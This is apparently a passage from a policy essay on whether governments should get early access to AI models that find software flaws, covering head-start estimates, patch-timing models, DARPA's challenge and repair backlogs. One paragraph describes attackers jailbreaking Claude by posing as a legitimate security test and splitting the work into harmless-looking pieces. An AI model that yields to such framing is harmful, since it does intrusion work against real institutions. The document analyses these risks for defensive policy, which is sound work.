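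Other tests show a wider gap. The testing firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, whereas GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar test. In another Irregular test, models had to find flaws planted in open-source code. About 80% of GLM-5.3's successful runs drew on code it had reproduced from memory, so they are poor evidence that it can find previously unknown flaws. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to which CAISI belongs, estimated that the model was around four months behind the leading American models.

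By autumn there was also evidence from live, better-defended networks. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai won a three-month hacking contest by using Z.ai's open-weight models to find holes in networks run by government agencies, banks, hotels and airlines. Tenzai works on the defenders' side, but attackers can download the same models.

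On 1 December AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had not planted a route for attackers. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took it over in every completed run. The successor's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to alarms, and a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations, still thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Assuming open models lag 4 to 6 months behind, he expects them to have Astra's cyber abilities during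 2027.

These results come from researchers and security companies, so they are good evidence of what attackers could do but weak evidence of how many are doing it. Telepolis.pl's *Chiny przeszły do ofensywy. Używają w tym celu sztucznej inteligencji* reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had Claude do 80 to 90% of the work in an actual campaign against about 30 institutions, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group told the model that it was helping with a legitimate security test and split the work into harmless-looking pieces. These attackers used a closed model rather than waiting for an open one. The head start over anyone who can fool a closed model this way lasts only until the developer sells that model to the public.

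Skilled people can also do a lot with a weaker tool. An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, pointed out that researchers are getting better at finding bugs with open models that are well behind the leaders. The head start therefore varies by flaw. It may already be over for an obvious mistake, while an exploit that only the best models can build may stay out of most attackers' reach for half a year.

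Defenders' tools will also have improved by then. Before Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed models can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as the best open ones. Whoever receives each new model early gets another short head start, and attackers then gain the abilities of the previous one.

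The first premise is the best supported of the three. Estimates of defenders' head start vary, but all are under a year. They range from the three to six months that Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave for China in June to the eight months that two researchers estimated from past trends that same month.

### Whether the flaws run out

Suppose a program contains ten thousand flaws and defenders fix a hundred of them. An attacker who then finds a flaw at random will almost certainly find one of the other 9,900, so the fixes protect hardly anyone. If the program had only 120 flaws, the same hundred fixes would leave the attacker only 20 to find. Fixing flaws early helps only if it leaves few others to find, which researchers call depletion, or if attackers tend to find the same flaws as defenders.

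Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), looked for depletion and found little sign of it. He reasoned that a given release of a program has a fixed number of flaws, so if people are using up the supply, discoveries should slow down as the release gets older. He sorted records of flaws from a US government database by the age of the program for four operating systems, and by the age of the flaw for those introduced in each year from 1997 to 2000. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1 showed no visible slowdown over several years. Of the four yearly groups, only the flaws from 1999 showed a clear slowdown.

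He then combined 1,391 flaws into one curve, knowing that this would exaggerate any decline because a young program cannot yet have old flaws. Even on that curve, people would have taken about two and a half years to find half the flaws (elsewhere in the paper he says three and a half). He could not rule out that there was no depletion at all.

Rescorla drew an uncomfortable conclusion about fixing. A published patch brings attacks on everyone who has not updated. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, the flaw does no harm unless an attacker finds it too, which happens with probability p. There is then a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, before the flaw becomes public and causes the usual damage. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

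p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Suppose the public attacks would do 100 units of damage and the secret ones 20. Disclosure then reduces the expected damage only if the chance of an attacker finding the flaw is above 83%. If the supply of flaws is nearly endless, that chance is close to zero, and publishing the fix does more harm than good. Even if attackers would find every flaw eventually, Rescorla thought the delay had some value, since most people would rather suffer the same harm next year than today.

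His data are much less useful as a guide to 2026. He could not measure how hard people were searching, and if more people search each year, the number of discoveries can hold steady even as the supply of flaws shrinks. He also assumed that people find flaws in random order, which he conceded was unfavourable to the case for searching. Language models may search less randomly than people, because many of them will rank the same files as risky and try the same ideas. If so, attackers' models will repeat more of the defenders' finds, which makes each fix worth more. Finally, p was low partly because few attackers had the skill to look. It will rise if thousands of attackers are about to get a tool that searches cheaply, as the head-start argument claims.

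Andy Ozment and Schechter got a more encouraging answer in *Milk or Wine* (2006), which followed a single, carefully maintained system, OpenBSD, through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. About 61% of the code was what they called foundational, meaning that it dated from before the first version they studied and had not changed since. Of the reported flaws, 62% were equally old. There was strong statistical evidence that reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time, but the decline was slow, and half of the flaws took at least 2.6 years to come to light. A smaller analysis, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), had suggested that depletion started earlier and went faster, but its published version now refers readers to the later figures.

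Later studies support the finding that depletion is real and slow. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable over time, although today's developers were not necessarily writing safer code. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, a large study of open-source software, found that a flaw survives for about four years on average. The average was about two years for Chromium, the code behind Chrome, and seven for OpenSSL, a cryptography library.

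All of these studies count only the flaws that somebody found. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was in the code for most of the years that Ozment and Schechter examined, so their curve showed only how fast people were using up the flaws that people could find.

Scans by AI models also suggest that one search can leave many flaws undiscovered. Mythos Preview found hundreds of flaws in Firefox soon after Claude Opus 4.6 had searched it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports a direct comparison by XBOW, a company that tests systems by attacking them. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could read the source code. So a better model finds flaws that an earlier one missed. Neither result shows whether repeated scans with the same model would stop finding new flaws, and Mozilla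 changed both the model and its methods between its two Firefox searches. Testing this would require scanning unchanged code repeatedly with one model and a fixed budget, and counting the new flaws each time.

However, the argument only requires defenders to remove the flaws that attackers' models will be able to find. A defender with the stronger model could in principle fix most of those before attackers have a model that can find them. But one remaining flaw may be enough for an attack to succeed. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) describe an earlier result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, that extra effort in searching helps the attacker when both sides invest little and helps the defender when both invest a great deal. A small calculation shows why. If an attacker finds ten flaws at random among those within reach, and defenders have already fixed 60%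 of the flaws within reach, the chance that all ten are useless is about 0.6%. If defenders have fixed 95%, the chance is about 60%.

A half-finished search therefore does much less good than its number of fixes suggests. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, but Murphy and Stone note that new features, suppliers' updates and even bug fixes introduce new flaws, so defenders have to repeat the search for as long as people keep changing the code. The second premise is most plausible for old, stable code that defenders search thoroughly. Researchers have measured how often two searchers find the same flaw, and a later section gives the rates.

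### Whether the fixes arrive in time

A simple model shows how the delays add up. It is illustrative, and its numbers are examples and not measurements. Defenders get an AI model on day 0 and find a flaw at once. Attackers get a comparable model on day L, the end of the head start. The government withholds the finding for an exclusive period of e days, the maintainer then takes r days to write a fix, and from then on half of the remaining unprotected systems install it every h days. The share of systems protected when attackers arrive is

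1 − 2^(−(L − e − r)/h)

The time left to install the fix is L − e − r. If this is zero or less, no system has the fix in time. The table uses r = 20 and h = 30.

| Head start (L) | Protected with no exclusive period | Protected with a 30-day exclusive period |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 60% | 21% |
| 120 days | 90% | 80% |
| 150 days | 95% | 90% |
| 210 days | 99% | 98% |

AISI's range of 4 to 7 months corresponds roughly to the last three rows. A head start helps a great deal, but an exclusive period that delays the software's makers reduces the benefit. With these numbers, 30 days of withholding doubles the share of unprotected systems whatever the length of the head start, from 5% to 10% when it is long and from 40% to 79% when it is short. Z.ai's two-week delay has the opposite effect, because two extra weeks of head start would reduce the unprotected share by a little over a quarter.

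In many cases, slow repair leaves more systems unprotected than the exclusive period does. If it takes 90 days for half of the systems to update, a 150-day head start protects 63% of all systems with no exclusive period and 54% with a 30-day one. The maintainer's speed matters just as much. If writing the fix takes 90 days, the customary limit before a finder publishes, a 120-day head start protects half of the systems. Adding a 30-day exclusive period reduces that to zero.

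The harm from an exclusive period depends on how the government uses it. If an agency passes each flaw to the maintainer on the day it finds it, e is zero for that flaw, even if nobody else may use the model. The public then loses only the searches that Mozilla, Microsoft and others would have run in the meantime. If the agency finds a flaw in software that nobody else would have searched, the public is still better off with a fix that arrives 30 days late than with no fix.

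The formula assumes that attackers reach a comparable model on a fixed day whatever the government does, so every day of exclusive use shortens the head start. That assumption fits a rival developer that makes its own discoveries. But Kratsios alleges that Chinese companies catch up largely by distilling public American models. If so, a review that delays public release by 30 days would delay the copies too. The exclusive period would then shorten the head start by less than the table suggests, and might not shorten it at all if the software's makers still got the model the same number of days before the public. Nobody outside those companies knows how much of their progress comes from copying.

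The formula's largest omission is that a patch reveals the flaw. With a 60-day head start and no withholding, the maintainer publishes the fix on day 20, and the formula assumes systems then have 40 days to install it before attacks begin. But attackers can start working backwards from the fix as soon as it is published. If a skilled person needs two weeks to turn the patch into an exploit, only 28% of systems are protected by then. If a model does it in one day, as Mythos Preview has done, the figure is about 2%. This is Rescorla's objection again, that the repair may bring the attack forward for everyone who has not updated. He allowed that the balance could change if makers could fix flaws without revealing them, or if automatic updates spread. The NCSC now advises organisations to install patches within hours, which is about the speed a one-day exploit requires.

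The formula also assumes that every system is updated in the same way, so protection rises smoothly towards 100%. In reality, many organisations update late or never. In a British government survey cited by Murphy and Stone, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The formula further assumes that defenders find every flaw on day 0 and that maintainers fix the thousandth as quickly as the first. If defenders find flaws throughout the head start and maintainers develop a backlog, there is far less time than L to deal with the later ones.

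Some flaws cannot be fixed with a software patch. Organisations make configuration mistakes in their own networks, like the one in Zero Energy's router, and a software company cannot correct those remotely. Early access for large software makers protects against flaws in their products, but a hospital with a badly arranged network still needs somebody to examine it. Different defenders therefore need the tools for different reasons, and an early search by one agency or a few companies covers only part of the danger.

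### Adaptation buffers

Some researchers call the head start an adaptation buffer, meaning the time society has to prepare between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) apply the idea to cyber defence in *Beyond Glasswing*. Models currently speed up finding flaws more than fixing them, so if everyone gets a powerful model on the same day, discoveries arrive faster than maintainers can test and ship patches. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this with a pandemic in which patients are treatable but arrive faster than hospitals can admit them. Restricting access to the model for a while slows the rate at which new flaws are found.

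Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restricting a model has drawbacks. People get its other benefits later, outsiders cannot easily check its developer's claims about it, and organisations without access fall behind those that have it. The buffer also helps only if defenders use it to improve their defences. They compare a wasted buffer to China's "zero Covid" policy, which held back the virus for two years. Too few vulnerable old people took the vaccines, which were weaker than the Western ones, and a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. Similarly, a government could restrict a model for six months and still leave hospitals and water companies no better defended against attackers than they were at the start.

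They propose using the time to decide which defenders need help first, turn AI models into tools those defenders can operate, and supply engineers to install them. This work should include automatic patching and tracking which machines run which software, as well as searching for flaws. It shortens r and h in the model above, so it helps even when nobody can lengthen L. The model also explains why a head start may be worth far more to a browser company that can update most of its users in weeks than to a small utility that has no one to read vulnerability reports.

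The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 look short by this standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) reports on a June panel that included Amy Robertson, the chief engineer for cyber intelligence at MITRE, a US defence contractor. She said a month might be long enough to find some of the worst flaws, but she did not think it was long enough for the organisations that defend networks to prepare a response. Defenders have to confirm the findings, decide which to fix first and coordinate patches across many suppliers, and she and others on the panel said none of this can be done in a month.

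Her objection supports giving the government longer, such as the 90 days in the Order's earlier draft, only if the agency shares what it finds. With a 150-day head start and the repair times in the table, 60% of systems would be protected if the agency withheld its findings for 90 days, compared with 90% after a 30-day exclusive period and 95% with no exclusive period. Robertson advised making sure that whoever gets early access can act on the findings and share the lessons widely. An agency can do both within 30 days if it involves the maintainers of the affected software from the first day.

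## What a government can add to what companies do

In the spring of 2026, the organisations that could get flaws fixed soonest were mostly software companies. Mozilla and Cloudflare had the model, their own code and engineers who could ship a patch. They also had a commercial motive, since a company may lose customers if attackers keep breaking into its product. If every owner of important software did the same, a state search would mostly repeat their work. The case for state action therefore depends on there being software that companies will not search or are not allowed to search.

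Government departments run programs that no outsider has permission to test. Many companies build on free code that none of them owns, so each can leave the search for flaws to the others. Hospitals, water companies and local councils depend on equipment they lack the money and staff to examine. A state can help in all these cases, but that does not mean it needs a model before anyone else.

### Systems that only the state may examine

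Britain has published the most detailed account of a government using AI models to find vulnerabilities in its own software. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science ministry, ran weekly hackathons for a month with nine government organisations and specialists from AISI and the NCSC. They searched code that departments had put online. British departments publish new code unless they have a specific reason not to. The organisers gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools, according to the centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

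One team passed every code repository through six AI agents. Each agent checked the previous one's conclusions for errors, and a person then checked the result line by line. In one case, an agent lowered a flaw's rating after finding that a backup mechanism already limited the damage. Another team ran conventional scanning tools first and had the models use the results as leads to search for small weaknesses that an attacker could combine. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of instructions that other staff could reuse.

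The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on using the models, or about £32 per finding, not counting salaries. The worst weaknesses would have let an outsider skip a login, read private data or run their own code. Departments fixed every critical weakness and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

One critical flaw was in a repository behind an important digital service. The repository used GitHub Actions, which runs jobs such as tests automatically. Anyone can propose changes to public code, and the usual protections limit which jobs a proposal can start. In this repository, a comment on a proposal could also start a job, and the protections did not cover comments. The job copied text from the comment into its settings and then executed that text. A stranger could therefore have written a command in a comment, run it on the machine doing the job and tried to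 steal the credentials stored there. An attacker might then have used those credentials to approve their own changes to the service's code.

According to the Centre, departments already knew about some of the 407 weaknesses and had guarded against them. They gave priority to patching the critical and high-risk ones that they thought an attacker could exploit. The Centre doesn't say how many findings the teams confirmed or how many they fixed, so 407 is an upper limit on the new flaws. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, claimed more than the Centre did, writing that the government had discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities.

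The Centre also does not name the models the teams used. It mentions Mythos and GPT-5.5 only as background, although the reusable instructions were "Claude Skills", a feature of Anthropic's products. The teams found that the choice of model mattered less than how they used it. This agrees with AISI research cited by the Centre, which shows that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well. That weakens the case for giving governments first use, because if a department can find most of the same flaws with a model already on sale, it gains more by starting now than by waiting for a month of early access to a newer one.

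Anyone could have searched the code used in the hackathons, so they are an imperfect example of a search that only the state may do. Only the departments could install the fixes, but the state's permission matters most for software and networks that outsiders never see. The Centre started with public code partly because it could send that code to AI companies with little extra review, and it plans to search closed code next. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks that AISI spent using models to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud platform. A software supplier could not have done this for AISI, because such mistakes come from how AISI set up the platform. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats* (Witts, 2026) reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said models used inside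 the British government were finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

The evidence from American classified systems is more dramatic but much less certain. On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, told a Senate committee that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. Later that month an unnamed official gave a narrower account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together under Project Glasswing, and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

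Warner described successful exploits, while the official described only the finding of flaws. Some people also took Warner to mean that an outsider had broken in. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* corrected this, explaining that the NSA had used Mythos to probe its own networks in a controlled exercise. Neither Warner nor the official said how many systems the agencies tested, what access the testers started with or whether anyone was trying to stop them. Starting access matters a great deal because an outside attacker, unlike a tester working from inside, would first have to reach the classified network.

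The result may also reflect the state of the systems more than the ability of Mythos. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift its restrictions on those models, so they had a reason to play down the danger, but many of them regularly used other models, including open ones, for the same work. The security specialists consulted for IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) advised organisations to isolate old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernise and monitor them more closely now, and to plan replacements over a longer period.

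Even on the official's account, sensitive government systems contained flaws that a model could find in hours, and no company could have looked for them without an invitation. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, makes a similar point about software that the US government owns and maintains. Glasswing's members search commercial and open-source programs, they write, but the government has the main responsibility for finding flaws in its own software and writing patches. They want the White House budget office to order agencies to search this software, starting with the programs already classed as critical.

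Citizens also cannot switch to another provider when a government service fails. In late November 2026 an AI-assisted attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Millions of claimants still could not reach many of its online services on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The government had not said who was responsible. There is no public explanation of how the attackers got in, so the attack does not show whether the hackathons are useful.

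A state can have the right to examine a system without having the skill to do it. American agencies worked with Anthropic on the classified test, and a private contractor with security clearance could do much of the scanning. Repairs can also go wrong. On 17 November the NSA's internal network, which stores and shares classified information, went down. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* traced the failure to urgent patching of PHP, a programming language that runs most websites, and reported that AI had helped to find the flaws. A day later, Matishak's (2026) *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* reported that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the vulnerability. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. In Britain, by contrast, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October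 that a central monitoring service had helped departments cut the time they take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that he also announced an urgent search of government systems with frontier models, led by ministers.

This reason supports state-led vulnerability discovery in the state's own systems, with access to good models at about the same time as other leading defenders. It does not support an exclusive period, because withholding a model from Mozilla does not help a ministry patch its own code faster. A classified network might justify some early access, since technicians may need weeks to install a model where it cannot send secrets to its developer, though they could do this while other defenders were already using the model. The NSA wants more than this reason justifies. Its deputy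 director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

### Shared software that nobody pays to search

Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from benefiting and one person's use leaves no less for the rest. A patch for a free code library is a public good because everyone who uses the library can install the patch, whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose finding and fixing a library's flaws costs $50,000 and would save each of the 10,000 companies that use it $100 in expected losses. The fixes are worth $1 million in total, but a company that paid for them alone would spend $50,000 to save $100. Each company does best by waiting for another to pay, so the flaws don't get fixed.

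The argument is weaker when one user is very large. If a cloud company among the 10,000 would avoid $200,000 of losses, it will pay for the whole search and the others will benefit for free. Glasswing's partners search the open-source code they depend on, and Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 projects, most of which it presumably does not need for its own business. So companies already supply some of this public good. But they can stop whenever their priorities change, and they have least reason to search a library that thousands of small organisations use but no large company does. Public money is most useful for searching libraries like that. If a government offered to pay for searches of every library, it might only replace money that large companies would have spent.

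The US government had tested one way of paying for such searches before Mythos existed. From 2023 to 2025, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, ran the AI Cyber Challenge with its health counterpart. Teams built "cyber reasoning systems", programs that use language models to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the challenge, says the software came from real projects written in C and Java.

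DARPA planted flaws in copies of this software. The organisers knew where those flaws were, so they could count how many the systems missed, which nobody can do in an ordinary search. DARPA tested nearly 40 systems for the 2024 semifinal, on software including the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and the database engine SQLite (DARPA, 2024). Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems searched 54 million lines of code. The table combines results from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

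| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Code repositories | 5 | 28 |
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected the number to 63, so older reports give lower success rates. The teams patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. In one place, DARPA's announcement mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found.

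The 18 real flaws are better evidence of practical value, because nobody had planted them for the systems to find. The teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java code. They patched none of the six real flaws in C, the language of most operating systems, although the maintainers had found and fixed one of the six in the meantime. So in 2025 the systems could find unknown flaws in important C programs but had not shown that they could repair them.

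DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. In the presentation, a task means one successful submission, which might be a demonstration of a flaw, a patch, an assessment of somebody else's bug report or a bundle linking these. The final used $359,000 of computing and model time, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, planted and real, that the teams found. Divided among the 54 patches instead, the same total comes to about $6,600 each. These figures are much higher than $152 partly because seven teams were searching the same code and several could succeed with the same flaw. They are still low, though they leave out the teams' labour and $8.5 million in prizes for the top three.

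All seven finalists agreed to publish their systems as open-source software. DARPA and the health agency then offered $1.4 million more to finalists who used their systems on important real software. Each finalist could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in all. By March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw. The British government paid far less per finding, but it counted only the cost of using the models, whereas DARPA was paying people to choose targets and work with the maintainers.

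By November 2026 Anthropic had reported about sixty times as many open-source flaws from its own search as the finalists found in their paid period. A company with a better model and more computing power can easily outdo the state on the number of flaws found. DARPA's more lasting contribution may be the tools, which maintainers can run, inspect and change without Anthropic's permission. Cybersecurity Dive describes them as far cheaper to run than the big AI companies' products. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which came second, said that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a search with Claude and get very little useful information. His firm makes a rival tool, so independent cost comparisons would be more convincing.

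Attackers can download the published tools too. DARPA accepted that risk, and its programme was close to the opposite of an exclusive period. The government did not need priority access to models to run it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in model credits. The public-good argument therefore supports state-led vulnerability discovery in which a public body chooses neglected software and pays for the search, but not giving governments the tools first. Rules on who receives a model matter here only if they exclude the people doing the searching.

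### Operators who cannot use the tools alone

DARPA had less success with the owners of critical infrastructure, although the tools were cheap or even free. Theori, the firm that came third, signed agreements with fewer than five owners to search for flaws. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, while others trusted their own staff to cope. He said that some wanted help but could not get permission, and called this red tape the biggest limitation so far.

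Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt expected this difficulty. They argue that programmes such as Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives specially tuned models to vetted security specialists, concentrate too much on who may use a model. A hospital that receives access still has to connect the model to its systems, interpret the output and act on it. Its machines run all day, so it cannot install every patch immediately, and many flaws may not be worth the interruption. Unless someone helps the hospital decide which flaws matter, finding them faster mostly adds to the list it has to sort through.

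They also think developers choose members without knowing enough about the threat. The US government has classified intelligence about attackers and knows which systems its agencies and the country's infrastructure depend on. A developer might pass over a small company whose software controls many water pumps, while officials might know to include it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a city with thousands of machines may be better off with a cheap model that it can use everywhere.

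Part of this criticism is out of date. Their memo describes federal agencies and infrastructure operators as less involved in the developers' schemes, but in June Anthropic added organisations in power, water and healthcare to Glasswing. Developers can widen their schemes without a government's help, but they are less likely to send engineers to a rural hospital or work out how to protect a pump that nobody can patch. For such cases, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that national laboratories, developers and operators build AI tools that recommend other protections, based on intelligence about current attacks and the operator's own network.

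Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, gave similar advice in November, according to Townhall's *Former National Security Official Offers Interesting Reason for Wave of Outages* (2026). She would start with water, hospitals and power, use AI to search and repair the code, and build AI defences around systems that cannot be patched. In one encouraging example, Trail of Bits has worked with the US health department to look for flaws in medical devices. Its engineer Michael Brown said strong partnerships with healthcare providers and their suppliers had led to many fixes. The firm had to build a new system for this work because a device often contains only machine code, which language models read less well than source code.

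The example also suggests that a small operator may not need the model itself. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that every member of a restricted programme gives thieves another possible way to steal it, and a clinic with no security staff would struggle to protect a powerful hacking tool. A trusted team could run the model and bring the clinic the results. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt suggest a similar arrangement, in which CISA and the NSA first test automated attack exercises on federal networks and CISA later extends its assessments to local authorities and infrastructure operators. This would rely on CISA, which has lost over 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026).

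The government's knowledge of attackers and infrastructure is some reason to give it a say in who receives the tools. Officials could nominate organisations that a developer has overlooked and explain why they matter, without needing a veto over other recipients. The nominated organisations would still need practical help. If a public body provides it by searching an operator's systems at the operator's request, that is state-led vulnerability discovery. First use of a new model adds nothing to this help, because a utility that struggles with today's models will also struggle with next month's.

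### Money without priority

If operators mainly lack money, Congress could give it to them and leave developers to decide when each model is ready. In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Kertai and Castro (2026) made such a proposal ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Congress would create a one-time, $500 million matching-credit programme to pay for using frontier models to find and reduce vulnerabilities in critical or widely used systems. That is five times the credits that Anthropic committed to Glasswing, but far less than the tens of billions of dollars that Kertai and Castro say cyberattacks cost the United States each year. The government would add to contributions from others, but the paper does not specify who would contribute or in what proportion.

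By a rough calculation, $500 million would cover the model costs of between about 6,700 and more than 250,000 organisations. The higher figure is based on the bill for the British hackathons, which Muncaster converts to $17,467, or about $1,900 for each of the nine organisations. The lower figure uses the $75,000 that Brunson mentioned for a large private search. The British price is probably too low for most organisations, because the teams searched only public code for a month. Even so, the model was a small part of the expense, and the British teams found that AI agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them. Credits for more searching would add to that backlog unless the programme also paid for people to check and repair the flaws.

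The matching requirement could also exclude those who need help most. A bank can easily pay half the cost of a search, but a volunteer who maintains a software library in the evenings may have only time to contribute. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends a broader use of public money. Under its proposal, Congress would fund work by open-source developers, small businesses and local utilities, and technical expertise would accompany the money.

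Money also cannot buy a model that the developer is not selling. In April the NSA was using Mythos Preview but CISA did not have it, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A larger budget would not have changed that, because Anthropic was choosing who got access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that the White House negotiate agreements with developers to give agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators access to current and future models. Such agreements would have given CISA early access without making Mozilla or Microsoft wait.

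Public funding also can't protect defenders from the government's own decisions. In June the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers, including American defenders. Muncaster pointed out that the order also put the British hackathons in doubt. Defenders who rely on one restricted model can lose it overnight, which is a practical reason to fund open tools like DARPA's as well.

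If a developer has too little computing power to serve every defender at once, someone has to go first, and neither credits nor signed agreements remove that shortage. In that case, the three reasons for state action would put a government first only for work that it alone can do, such as searching a classified network. For a browser or a widely used library, the people who can write and ship the patch should come before an agency that would have to send them its findings. CSIS supports the Order's 30-day review, but as a check for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before release.

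## Why finding flaws is not enough: repair, patching and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

A government agency that finds flaws in other people's software protects nobody until maintainers fix them and users install the fixes. Many security specialists therefore object that better search tools, whoever gets them first, address the wrong problem. Aspen Digital, the technology policy programme of the Aspen Institute, reviewed the months after the announcement of Mythos Preview and concluded that defenders are now limited by a shortage of people to check findings, write fixes and install them, and no longer by the difficulty of finding vulnerabilities. If so, a government that searches first may mostly add to the backlog of flaws waiting to be checked and fixed.

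### From a finding to a protected machine

To repair a flaw, somebody has to confirm that it is real, discard duplicate reports, rank it against other work, write a fix, test the fix, distribute it, and install it on the affected machines. Good measurements exist for only some of these seven steps.

Confirming a reported flaw takes less effort than it did when most AI reports were useless, but there are far more reports to confirm. By November, outside firms had checked only about a sixth of Anthropic's open-source findings. If the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without outside review are as accurate as the reviewed ones, maintainers have to weed out about 190 false alarms.

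Nobody has published how much delay removing duplicates adds, but duplicates are common enough that Anthropic had to lower its own totals in the autumn. Ranking flaws by severity is also hard to automate fully. Models tend to rate flaws as more severe than maintainers do, so someone who knows the software still has to check them.

Open-source projects fall furthest behind in writing fixes. By 22 May, according to Aspen Digital, Anthropic had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Reviewers had confirmed 1,587 of those the model rated high or critical. Anthropic had passed an estimated 530 of these to maintainers, who had patched 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not design fixes fast enough.

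Judging by Anthropic's dashboard, the number of reported but unpatched flaws of all severities grew from 1,499 on 22 May to 4,458 on 2 November. Between those dates, Anthropic reported six or seven flaws for every one that maintainers patched. These totals somewhat exaggerate the problem, because maintainers had not yet had the customary 90 days to fix the newest flaws, some reports are false alarms, and some projects release fixes without announcing them. But these factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

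No one seems to measure testing separately, but a hurried patch can itself cause damage, as may have happened on the NSA's internal network in November.

Distribution is slow when a fix has to pass through several companies. Nearly every maker of firmware, the code that starts a computer, builds on an open-source project called EDK II. A 16-year-old flaw in EDK II, reported in October, lets an attacker take over a machine while it starts from a network. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) lists AMI, Insyde, Phoenix and Microsoft among the companies whose firmware uses EDK II. Each has to add the fix to its own version before computer owners can install it.

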